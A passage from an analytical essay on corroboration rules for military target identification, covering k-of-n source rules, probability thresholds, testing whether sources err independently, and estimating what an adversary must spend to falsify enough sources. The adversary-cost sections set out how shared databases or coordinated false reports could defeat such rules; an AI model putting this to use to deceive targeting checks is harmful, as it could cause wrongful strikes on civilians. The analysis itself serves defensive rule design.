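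Staff get the same result by counting trucks. One source supports the identification for 180 of the 200 launchers and 40 of the 800 other trucks. A second source also supports it for 162 of those 180 launchers (90 per cent), but for only 2 of those 40 other trucks (5 per cent).

Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, which is satisfied when at least k of n named sources agree. The table gives results for several values of k and n, rounded except for the last figure.

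| Rule | Launchers identified | Launchers missed | Other trucks wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Either of two | 198 | 2 | 78 |
| Both of two | 162 | 38 | 2 |
| Any one of three | 200 | 0 | 114 |
| Two of three | 194 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 146 | 54 | 0.1 |

Raising k without adding sources always reduces wrong identifications but increases missed launchers. Requiring both of two sources to agree, instead of accepting either one, cuts wrong identifications from 78 to 2 but raises missed launchers from 2 to 38. Requiring any two of three sources to agree produces fewer of both errors than relying on a single source. Compared with requiring both of two, it finds 32 more launchers but makes about 4 more wrong identifications. A command that can add another sensor may gain more from raising n than from changing k.

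The rule also has to cover a source that doesn't report. Abdelkader and colleagues note that if decisions are missing, the threshold must be adjusted to the number available. If cloud blocks the drone's view, "two of three" becomes "both of two", and the number of missed launchers rises to 38. If an officer instead accepts a report from either remaining source, the table's row with 78 wrong identifications applies. Switching to "either of two" should need the same authority as rewriting the rule.

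All these figures depend on one flagged truck in five being a launcher. In a quiet province where the share is one in a hundred, two agreeing sources raise the odds that a truck is a launcher only to about 3.3 to 1, so nearly a quarter of the identifications would be wrong. This is because there are far more innocent trucks for each launcher, even though the sensors are no worse. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the same warning about air combat. On test ranges in the early 1990s, a few per cent of the targets that the equipment identified as hostile were friendly. If most of the aircraft are friendly, even a small error rate can cause as many losses as the enemy does. The number of sources that was enough in one campaign may therefore be too low for the next.

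### How the cost of each error sets the number

A commander with three sources can choose how many must agree (k) by deciding how many missed launchers are as bad as one wrong strike. Requiring all three to agree instead of two prevents 5.7 wrong identifications but misses 48.6 more launchers, or about 8.5 for each wrong identification prevented. If a wrong strike is more than 8.5 times as bad as a missed launcher, the commander should require all three. Accepting any one source makes sense only if a missed launcher is at least 20 times as bad as a wrong strike.

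The second condition can hold in the defence of an aircraft carrier, even though it sounds extreme. Because a single attacker may sink the ship, the Navy crews described earlier had trained to treat any unidentified aircraft as hostile, without needing even one source of evidence against it.

The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts carrier defence with NATO's plans for defending a wide area of Europe, which led to the opposite rule, that pilots needed positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile. An intruder that passed the first fighters would meet a belt of missiles, then more fighters, and finally the guns and missiles around its target. Shooting down a friendly aircraft would be as bad there as at sea, but letting an enemy pass would matter much less, because other defenders would have a chance to stop it. The two rules also call for different equipment. The carrier's defenders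 mainly need a reliable way to recognise friends, while area defenders need a way to recognise enemies, because without one they would never fire.

Tank crews are closer to the carrier's position, since the crew that fires first usually wins. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Pentagon chart on which the confidence a shooter needs before firing falls as the perceived danger rises. It also reports that in air-defence training, gunners who had just been attacked by "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. This is partly reasonable, because an attack is evidence that enemies are nearby. But fear can lower the standard further than the danger justifies, and a number written down beforehand is harder to lower under stress. Staff who review the truck from a distant headquarters are not in danger, so they have less reason to use a tank crew's lower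 standard, unless the launcher is about to fire at someone.

Schmitt and Schauss express the same trade-off as a legal test. They would allow an attack on an uncertain target if the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the harm of a mistake multiplied by the chance of causing it. If the weapon is as likely to destroy a farm truck mistaken for a launcher as a real launcher, the odds that the identification is right must exceed the harm of a mistake divided by the value of success. If a mistake would be 50 times as bad as success would be good, the odds must exceed 50 to 1, so 81 to 1 is enough and 4.5 to 1 is not. They insist that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, since commanders cannot put exact numbers on these values. The formula also covers only the harm from misidentifying the target. Harm to bystanders near a correctly identified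 launcher requires a separate judgement.

Schmitt and Schauss discuss two other lawyers who would also vary the standard. Geoffrey Corn would require the least information for enemy military equipment, more for objects that normally have a civilian use, and the most for civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Adil Haque would require more certainty as the target's military value falls, because he considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss find Corn's tiers too rigid and object to Haque bringing moral philosophy into the law. But tiers are practical for someone drafting a rule. A command could require two sources for a military vehicle in open country and three for a building that is normally civilian.

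### A fixed count or a probability threshold

A command could let the targeting agent calculate the probability that the truck is a launcher and require, say, 95 per cent, instead of counting sources. Theory strongly supports this approach. Abdelkader and colleagues explain that counting is the best way to combine yes-or-no reports only if the sources are independent and equally reliable. Otherwise the best method is the Chair–Varshney rule, which uses the sources' likelihood ratios to give better sources more weight. Graded scores can improve on that, because reducing each observation to yes or no discards information.

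Unequal sources show what a count ignores. Suppose the detailed radar image still has a likelihood ratio of 18. The drone video is excellent, with a ratio of 95, and the radio intercepts are weak, with a ratio of 2. Starting from the same odds of 1 to 4, the evidence gives these results:

| Supporting evidence | Odds of a launcher | Probability | Passes a two-source rule | Passes a 95 per cent threshold |
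|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and radio | 9 to 1 | 90% | Yes | No |
| Video alone | About 24 to 1 | 96% | No | Yes |
| Radar and video | About 428 to 1 | 99.8% | Yes | Yes |

With these figures, the count rule accepts the weakest case and rejects a better one. That would be a good reason to prefer the threshold if honest error were the only danger.

But the probability is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. If the enemy starts using farm trucks that resemble launchers on video, the video's true likelihood ratio might drop from 95 to 5. Software that still uses 95 would report a 96 per cent chance of a launcher when the real figure was about 56. Video alone would pass the threshold, so an adversary would only have to fool the drone. A two-source rule would also perform worse than its designers expected, but it would still require a second source. A rule meant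 to stop an adversary from succeeding by manipulating one input must require more than one, however reliable any single input was in tests.

Averages can mislead even without an adversary. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) points out that a classification rule that minimises average loss can still have high error rates. A system with an average error rate of 5 per cent across civilian trucks could make almost no mistakes with delivery vans and a great many with mobile cranes. Machine-learning systems that combine sources have the same weakness, since their probabilities depend on training data that may not resemble the current battlefield.

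Simply counting how many sensors report a target can also work well. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) examines a fusion centre that knows how often its sensors raise false alarms but not how often they detect a real target. A plain count always outperformed one more elaborate rule that used the false-alarm rates and the quality of the communication links. That rule was badly designed, and another in the same study used the extra information well, but the result does show that more data about the sensors won't automatically produce better decisions. *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009) reports that counting is close to the best possible test if each detector responds to real signals far more often than to false ones. The right number of detectors to require still depends on how good they are,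 how correlated they are and how many false alarms the user will accept.

If the rule requires two sources to agree, an auditor can check compliance by finding two named sources and the time of each in the record. If the rule requires a minimum probability instead, the auditor has to reconstruct the model, its version and the error rates it used that day. An officer who wants to attack can also always argue for a more favourable estimate.

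The strongest arrangement uses both a count of sources and a probability. Analysts can use probabilities when they write the rule, to decide which sources qualify and how many each type of target needs. The order to the force then states the required number of sources. The agent's calculated probability can serve as an additional condition, so that a low probability blocks an identification even when enough sources agree, but a high one never replaces a missing source. In the example, radar and radio together would fail because 90 per cent is too low, and video alone would fail because it is only one source.

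### How recent the evidence must be

Two sources corroborate each other only if they concern the same object in the same condition. Schmitt and Schauss compare live drone video of an insurgent commander entering a building with a human source's report from several days earlier that he will be there at the time of the attack. Even if the informant is excellent, the report may be poor evidence of where the commander is now.

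A single age limit for all evidence would be too strict for some facts and too lax for others. A truck doing 40 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away within 15 minutes, so a position that old is nearly useless unless a sensor has kept the truck in view. An image that identifies the truck as a launcher stays valid as long as staff can be sure they are following the same vehicle. If they lose track of it and do not identify it again, a radar image of one truck and a video of another could be mistaken for two sources on the same truck. Evidence of a building's location can stay valid for years, while evidence of its use may stay valid for only days.

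Evidence about buildings can also go out of date, as it did in Belgrade. The Chinese embassy there had moved in 1996, but according to Tenet, every military and intelligence database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away, in 1999. US officials had visited the new building, but nobody had updated the address or consulted the people who knew about the move.

The rule should set an age limit on evidence for each combination of source and claim, based on how quickly the fact can change without anyone noticing. Age should be measured from the original observation.

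### What a contradiction does

A simple two-of-three rule accepts an identification that two sources support, even if the third disagrees. In the example, this rule produces about six wrong identifications, almost all from split votes. About one identification in ten is wrong when the sources split two to one in favour, compared with about one in a thousand when all three agree. The average error rate for the whole rule therefore makes the split cases look much safer than they are.

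An asymmetric rule requires several sources to support an attack but lets one credible contradiction stop it. For this to work, the system must distinguish a source that finds evidence against a launcher from one that simply fails to find a launcher. Video of farm workers unloading hay from the truck is a contradiction, while video that shows only cloud is not. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* allows a classifier to return "doubt" instead of choosing a class, and each source in a corroboration rule needs a similar option.

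To see the effect, suppose each source still supports the identification for 90 per cent of launchers, but is inconclusive for 9 per cent and wrongly contradicts it for 1 per cent. For the other trucks, it wrongly supports the identification in 5 per cent of cases, is inconclusive in 35 per cent and contradicts it in 60 per cent. The three rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Launchers identified | Other trucks wrongly identified |
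|---|---|---|
| Two of three, majority decides | 194 | 6 |
| Two of three, and any contradiction stops the attack | 190 | 2 |
| All three must support | 146 | 0.1 |

The asymmetric rule removes nearly two-thirds of the wrong identifications but misses about five more launchers. If staff treated every inconclusive report as a contradiction, they would in effect require all three sources to agree and would miss another 44 launchers.

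In Belgrade, an intelligence officer did raise a contradiction. According to Tenet, he had learned of the target by chance and remembered that the procurement agency's headquarters was a block away from the proposed location. On 4 May, three days before the strike, he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he left for training without managing to pass it on. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the building was on that night's list. When he rang Naples again, the aircraft was already on its way. Staff in Naples said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the agency.

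He never suspected that the target was an embassy, but under an asymmetric rule his specific, reasoned doubt about the location would have been enough to put it on hold on 4 May until somebody resolved the discrepancy. Porter Goss, who chaired the House intelligence committee, regarded the calls as a chance opportunity to avert the disaster, not as part of its direct cause. That is a fair account of how the error arose, but it also shows that the process depended on luck, because a doubt had no formal effect and no route to anyone senior enough to stop the strike.

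"Credible" is the hardest word in the rule to define. If any objection could stop an attack, a faulty sensor could protect every launcher in the area, and an adversary could try to manufacture objections. A reasonable test is that the contradiction must concern the exact proposition, come from a source that the rule would accept as support, and fall within the same age limit. The Belgrade officer's memory of an old report might fail the age limit, so the rule also needs a lesser response, in which a person's specific doubt pauses the process while staff look for fresh evidence. Lifting a hold should require evidence that explains the contradiction, such as proof that the video showed a different truck, because accepting a third supporting source instead would restore the majority vote.

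This is stricter than the legal duty to cancel an attack, since one contradictory report may not make it apparent that the target is not military. A command might reasonably let a senior officer override the hold and record the reason when a launcher is about to fire on a city. Even the carrier's defenders, who can fire without confirming that an approaching aircraft is hostile, hold their fire if it turns out to be friendly.

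## Testing whether the sources are independent

In the worked example, requiring both sources to agree left only 2 wrong identifications among the 800 innocent trucks, but that figure assumed the sources' errors were independent. If the radar and the radio analysts tend to be wrong about the same trucks, the second source catches fewer of the first one's mistakes. In the extreme case it catches none, and the rule adds delay without protection.

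### Independence given the truth

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. Applying that definition carelessly would rule out every good pair of sources, because good sources agree. In the worked example, radar supports the identification for 22 per cent of all flagged trucks, but for 75 per cent of those where radio traffic also supports it. The two sources are strongly associated simply because most of the trucks with radio support are launchers.

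A corroboration rule needs independence given the truth. To test for it, staff have to set the launchers aside and look only at the other trucks. The sources pass if a false report from one does not make a false report from the other more likely, so that for these trucks:

P(both wrong) = P(radar wrong) × P(radio wrong)

Staff can run the same test on the launchers, where an error means missing one. A pair of sources may pass one test and fail the other. For example, thick cloud can hide every launcher from two cameras without making either camera show one that isn't there. No matter how many reports he has, an auditor cannot run either test directly without knowing which trucks were launchers.

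Even if the two sources' past errors are statistically independent, an adversary may be able to falsify both sources with a single action it has not yet tried.

A difference in sensor type, agency or report does not prove that sources are independent. A drone's thermal and daylight cameras measure different kinds of light, but if the drone's navigation is off by 300 metres, both show the wrong truck. Two agencies may have studied the same satellite image, and three reports may all quote one informant. Conversely, two radars of the same model on separate aircraft can have independent random noise, although the same metal decoy would deceive both.

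### How sources come to share an error

The simplest reason sources may not be independent is that their information has a common origin. If a villager tells two intelligence officers about a launcher at a farm and each files a report, the command has two reports from one witness.

Circular reporting is harder to spot because the original report comes back looking new. Suppose an adversary posts a false message about a missile unit at the farm. An analyst mentions it in a daily summary, an allied headquarters repeats the summary's conclusion in its own assessment, and the targeting agent collects all three. Secrecy makes this worse because agencies hide their informants' identities, so a reader often can't tell that two reports repeat the same person's story. This problem contributed to the Curveball affair before the 2003 Iraq war.

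Cueing means telling a second source where to look and what to expect. Suppose radar mistakes 5 per cent of farm trucks for launchers, and a drone operator with no prior information does the same, but the operator's error rate rises to 20 per cent after hearing that radar has found a launcher. Cueing would then raise the number of farm trucks that both sources misidentify from 2 in 800 to 8 in 800. Some cueing is unavoidable because the operator needs coordinates, but he does not need to know what the radar algorithm concluded.

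Sources may also rely on the same reference data. If an intruder has altered the farm's database entry, the image analyst and the radio analyst will both interpret ambiguous evidence with that entry in mind. In a real case from 1999, the databases all gave the Chinese embassy's old address.

Shared processing can corrupt good observations before they reach the screen, as the faulty NORAD chip did in 1980. The same can happen when one computer-vision model labels both the radar image and the drone video, or when two AI models have learned similar mistakes.

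People with no connection to one another may still share an assumption, and a diagram of data flows would not reveal it. For example, if every analyst has learned that only launchers carry a long frame on the back, they will all mistake a truck with a grain conveyor for a launcher.

### What correlation does to the error rate

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly two sources' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sources are always wrong about the same trucks. If each source wrongly supports an identification with probability p, the chance that both do so is:

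P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two sources' errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability p². Correlation adds the covariance of the errors, ρp(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no error. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, the total is 0.0025 + 0.01425, or about 1.7 per cent, which means about 13 wrong identifications among 800 innocent trucks.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that one source is wrong if the other is | Chance that both are wrong | Wrong identifications among 800 trucks |
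|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.7% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 1.7% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 21 |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 40 |

A second source is still worth having at ρ = 0.3, since one source alone would produce 40 wrong identifications. But the odds that a confirmed truck is a launcher fall from 81:1 to about 12:1, assuming the sources still detect launchers independently. That is too low for the commander who needed odds of more than 50:1, and even a correlation of 0.04 would make the odds too low.

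Errors can be correlated even if the sources have nothing in common, because some trucks are harder to identify than others. Suppose 80 of the 800 innocent trucks are mobile cranes and timber lorries. Each sensor mistakes 32 per cent of these for launchers but only 2 per cent of the other trucks, so its average error rate is still 5 per cent. If the sensors err independently on each truck, they both mistake about 8 of the cranes and timber lorries for launchers, and hardly any of the others. Across all 800 trucks, the correlation between their errors is about 0.17.

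A different formula applies when staff average several measurements of a quantity, such as the truck's position. If n measurements are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent measurements:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three measurements are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 2.7. However many measurements are added, the equivalent number can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. The formula does not work for yes-or-no votes. Under it, two sources with ρ = 0.3 count as 1.54 sources, and raising 5 per cent to that power gives 8 wrong identifications instead of the correct 13.

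### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers have studied shared assumptions under controlled conditions, which is difficult to do in war. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The usual argument that this method is very reliable assumes that the versions fail independently.

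In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using a problem close to target identification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and determine whether they came from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

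Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed together. Writing the versions at two universities did not prevent shared faults either, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both.

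Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. To check whether three points were in a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities during earlier use. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

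Voting still improved reliability. The average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about one case in a million, judging by the published counts. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

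The experiment annoyed advocates of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

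In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They considered the number of identical faults irrelevant, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and those shared failures harm a voting system. UCLA had not tested for statistical independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested for it with 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. By Knight and Leveson's account, that group also rejected independence.

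The reply is convincing on the main point. The critics' objections about scale and experience were stronger, since these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a replication with AI coding agents that had a similar result. Agents from several companies wrote programs to the original specification in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, failures coincided on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

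Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well against mistakes that only one source makes, but much less well when most of the sources make the same mistake.

The experiments are better evidence about what happens when several analysts or algorithms must decide from sensor data what an ambiguous object is. They provide little evidence about whether radar noise and radio noise are correlated.

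### Common-cause modelling

Reliability engineers usually assume that backup equipment can fail together. A nuclear power station may have two pumps for the same job, but a flood, a bad batch of parts or a wrong maintenance instruction can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to model it, the beta-factor method, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a shared cause. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly:

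βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this gives about 1.6 per cent, close to the 1.7 per cent from the correlation formula. The engineers' version is more useful because the analyst has to look for causes that can be fixed, which a single correlation figure does not identify.

Engineers first decide which components belong in the same group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for similarities in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The equivalents for two intelligence sources would be the same task, the same supplier or training data, the same update schedule and the same platform or weather.

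The alpha-factor method uses records of past failures to estimate how often one component fails alone, how often two fail together, and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report separate estimates for different causes. Two pumps fail together in 1.07 per cent of all events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start, and in 3.47 per cent of those with environmental causes, such as abnormal temperature or debris.

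US nuclear plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but only about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates harder because there will be less data. A military command has even more difficulty getting data, because it may never learn what many of the objects it attacked were.

Experiments cannot replace such records for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that testing cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates these systems require. Testing can help with a targeting rule, which has a less demanding goal, but no realistic trial could prove a command's claim of one joint error in a million identifications.

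### Data counted twice in tracking networks

In military networks that share the positions of aircraft, ships and vehicles, circular reporting can make a position estimate seem more precise than it is. Suppose a ground station and an aircraft each estimate a truck's position with a typical error of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the typical error to about 7 metres. If both estimates come from one satellite fix, the error is still 10 metres, but software that treats them as independent will calculate 7, or 5 if it receives four copies of the fix.

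*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, demonstrates this with two simulated sensors. One sensor sends its data to the main node both directly and through an intermediate node, which combines it with the other sensor's data, so the main node receives the first sensor's information twice. Its tracks looked more precise than those from a network without the extra link, even though both networks used the same measurements. Removing the link from the first sensor to the intermediate node solved the problem.

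Gardner (2005), in *Horizontal Integration based upon Decentralized Data Fusion*, a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, explains that an arbitrary decentralised network cannot keep consistent records of how its estimates are correlated. A network with only one route between any two points avoids this problem, but a single broken link cuts it in two. Gardner warns that false precision could lead a force to misapply a high-precision weapon.

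Estimates can be correlated even if the nodes have never exchanged data, according to lecture slides from the British defence research programme UDRC. If two trackers predict that a truck will keep driving at a steady speed and it suddenly brakes, both will place it too far down the road.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how their errors are correlated. For estimates a and b, with uncertainties described by the covariance matrices A and B, it produces a combined estimate c with uncertainty C:

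C = (wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹)⁻¹

c = C(wA⁻¹a + (1 − w)B⁻¹b)

The software normally chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes C as small as possible. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of A⁻¹ and B⁻¹, where the ordinary formula for independent estimates adds them in full, so it never counts the same information twice. If neither original estimate understates its own error, the combined one won't either, however correlated the two originals are.

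The drawback of covariance intersection is that it is cautious. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that the method gains almost nothing from combining two estimates that are about equally uncertain in every direction. Combining two position estimates that are both accurate to 10 metres gives an estimate that is still accurate to 10 metres. The method does better when the estimates have different strengths. If one sensor is accurate to 10 metres east–west but only 100 metres north–south, and another has the opposite pattern, covariance intersection gives an accuracy of about 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 if the errors were known to be independent.

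Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a better method may exist.

The guarantee does not cover a falsified position, whose real error is normally much larger than its stated error. Gardner describes how such an estimate corrupts every estimate the network combines with it. His remedy is covariance union. If two reports are each supposedly accurate to a metre but lie a kilometre apart, covariance union replaces them with one estimate uncertain enough to include both. Gardner expects this to eliminate corrupted estimates in almost all practical situations. That seems optimistic against a deliberate deceiver, who can choose a false position close enough to the others to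 avoid triggering covariance union.

Covariance intersection applies to quantities such as position and speed, but a corroboration rule can adopt the same principle. If staff cannot establish where two reports came from, they should count them as one source.

### Auditing a pair of sources

An audit should begin by tracing each report to its first observation, when a sensor or a person detected something at the farm. Staff need the name of the sensor or witness, the time of the detection and every step since then. If a report is based on another report, they have to trace that one too. If it comes from a source that an agency refuses to identify, someone with the necessary clearance should check whether the two reports being compared share that source, and answer only yes or no.

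Next, staff list what the sources have in common. For the truck, the list might look like this:

| | Radar image | Radio intercepts | Drone video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | Satellite, 02:10 | Ground receiver, 02:25 | Drone camera, 02:40 |
| Who or what makes the identification | Computer-vision model | Radio analyst | Drone operator, with the same computer-vision model |
| Prior information | None | None | Coordinates and the words "possible launcher" |
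| Reference data | Library of launcher images | List of enemy radio frequencies | The same library of launcher images |
| Route to the commander | Combined map | Combined map | Combined map |

According to this list, radar and video share a model, a library of images and a cue, even though one uses radio pulses and the other uses light. Radar and radio traffic share only the combined map, so they are the more independent pair.

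Staff should then ask what single event could make both sources wrong. A convincing frame on the truck could deceive both radar and video, and so could a change to the image library. Neither would produce suspicious radio traffic, but someone who controlled the combined map could alter all three reports. Staff can deal with that risk by telephoning the receiver station, as the NORAD officers contacted their sensor sites in 1979. Estimating the resources an adversary would need to compromise each shared component is a separate calculation.

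The last part of the audit tests the second source without cueing. Testers could send drone operators to some sites with trucks that radar has flagged and others with ordinary farm trucks. The operators would receive the coordinates but not be told what radar had found, and would choose an answer from a fixed list that included "cannot tell". Testers should give a second group of operators the usual cue. If the cued operators wrongly report launchers more often, the difference measures the effect of cueing. Where the computer-vision model also labels the video, operators should record their own answer before they see the model's.

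Staff can check the results with a test from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Multiplying the two sources' error counts and dividing by the number of trials gives the number of shared errors to expect if the sources are independent. If radar and video are each wrong about 40 of 800 innocent trucks, they should both be wrong about 40 × 40 ÷ 800 = 2 of them by chance. Finding 13 would be more than eight standard deviations above that. The paper applies the test to AI-written programs, whose majority votes achieved less than half of the improvement that independence would have allowed.

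Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary and unusual cases separately, so that a few difficult cases do not dominate the result. Testers should likewise separate ordinary vehicles, such as delivery vans, from unusual ones, such as mobile cranes. They also need to test enough trucks. If the sources' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and the test includes only 100 innocent trucks, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the two sources will never be wrong about the same truck and will therefore look independent.

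If two sources fail any part of the audit, staff can count them as one source or remove what they share. Giving the drone operator a separate image library and withholding the cue may be cheaper than buying another sensor.

### Why correlation can rise under attack

A peacetime correlation is an average over the causes present during the test, and it can be misleading. In the pump data, environmental causes produced joint failures at more than three times the overall rate. Deliberate deception is another cause, and most peacetime records contain no examples of it.

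An adversary can also choose the hardest cases. In the earlier calculation, each sensor mistook 32 per cent of cranes and timber lorries for launchers. If the adversary sends only vehicles like these, both sensors will misidentify about 10 per cent of them, 40 times the 0.25 per cent that independence predicts for the whole population. The tester must measure how often both sources are wrong, because the errors are still independent within this group and a test of correlation alone would miss the problem.

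A shared component may cause no errors until somebody attacks it. If nobody has ever tampered with the image library, it has added nothing to the measured correlation. But an intruder who changes it can make both sources wrong about any truck he chooses. Doing this for 8 of the 800 innocent trucks would raise wrong identifications from 2 to about 10.

In war, jamming or smoke may degrade several sensors at once. Operators in a hurry are also more likely to pass on what they suspect the target is along with its coordinates.

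For these reasons, a command should not set its threshold from peacetime correlation alone. It should have a team act as the adversary, choosing the vehicles and attacking one shared component at a time, and record how often both sources are wrong. The worst result is a better basis for the rule than the average. If one change to the image library makes radar and video misidentify a farm truck in the same way every time, the rule should count them as one source, even if their peacetime errors were independent.

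## Estimating what the rule costs an adversary

An adversary can defeat a corroboration rule by falsifying just enough sources to satisfy it. The resources an attack requires are those needed for whichever sufficient set of falsifications takes the fewest. Auditors can estimate this minimum from what they know of the sources, but the adversary may find an easier method that they missed.

### The cheapest set of falsifications

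The truck's radar image and drone video failed the audit as a pair, so staff now count them as one imagery source. They have also recruited an informant near the farm, which brings the number of sources back to three. Suppose it would take an adversary 1 unit to fake the radio traffic, 3 to plant a false human report and 5 to falsify the imagery. The units can be money, time or risk of exposure, as long as staff use the same measure throughout.

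Under a two-of-three rule, the adversary needs to fake only the radio traffic and the human report, which takes 4 units. If all three sources must agree, the adversary must also fake the imagery, which raises the total to 9 units.

Both figures fall if one action can falsify several sources. Suppose the radio analyst, the informant's handler and the image analyst all check their evidence against the same database of sites. If changing the farm's entry costs an intruder 2 units and misleads all three, defeating either rule costs only 2. If the change misleads the handler and the image analyst but not the radio analyst, defeating the all-three rule costs 3, because the adversary must also fake the radio traffic.

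In general, for a rule that needs k sources:

price = min Σ c(a), over all sets of actions that together falsify at least k sources

Here c(a) is the cost of action a. With a handful of sources, staff can work through every combination by hand. Listing all the possible actions is harder. If the cost estimates are right, overlooking an action can only make the calculated cost too high, so staff should treat it as a maximum.

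| Rule | Cheapest separate falsifications | Price | Price if one database change misleads all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | Radio | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of three | Radio and human report | 4 | 2 |
| Imagery and one other | Imagery and radio | 6 | 2 |
| All three | Radio, human report and imagery | 9 | 2 |

Control engineers use a related measure called the security index, which *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) describes as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to remain undetectable. This amounts to the same calculation with every sensor counted as one unit.

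A command can also use the table to decide what to protect. Making the imagery ten times harder to falsify would not make the two-of-three rule harder to defeat, because the lowest-cost attack doesn't involve the imagery. Raising the cost of changing the database from 2 units to 20 would restore the adversary's costs of 4 and 9 units. Until the database is harder to change, adding a fourth source that relies on it would give no extra protection.

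Requiring imagery and one other source raises the estimated difficulty of deceiving the system from 4 to 6. But with the error rates of the worked example, that rule would identify 178 of the 200 launchers, 16 fewer than a rule accepting any two of the three sources. It would wrongly identify 4 trucks as launchers, compared with 6 under the other rule.

Nobody will know these costs precisely. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a literature review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), rates attacks on sensor hardware by the knowledge the attacker needs, the distance at which the attack works, and the cost and size of the equipment. Staff could rate their own sources in the same way, then check how much each estimate affects the total. For example, if planting a human report could cost anywhere from 1 to 10, defeating two of the three sources would cost between 2 and 6. The total cannot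 go higher because an adversary who found the human report too costly to plant would falsify the imagery instead.

The false radio traffic and the false report have to describe the same vehicle in the same place, so someone has to coordinate them. Adding up the effort of preparing each falsification separately also leaves out this coordination, which probably adds less work when the rule accepts evidence gathered half an hour apart.

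The rule deters only an adversary who would gain less from a wrong strike than they would have to spend to cause it. A decoy that draws one expensive missile may be worth a few units to them, but a strike that kills children and turns an ally against the war could be worth hundreds, and having to spend 4 or even 9 units would then not be much of an obstacle.

### One false source and many attempts

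An adversary who can falsify only one source may still succeed if another source happens to be wrong. Suppose he controls the radio traffic completely, and imagery analysis mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers. He can pass off a truck as a launcher every time if the system requires only radio, but in just 5 per cent of attempts if imagery must agree.

That is a large improvement, but he can try again with another truck. The chance of at least one success in N separate attempts, each with probability p, is:

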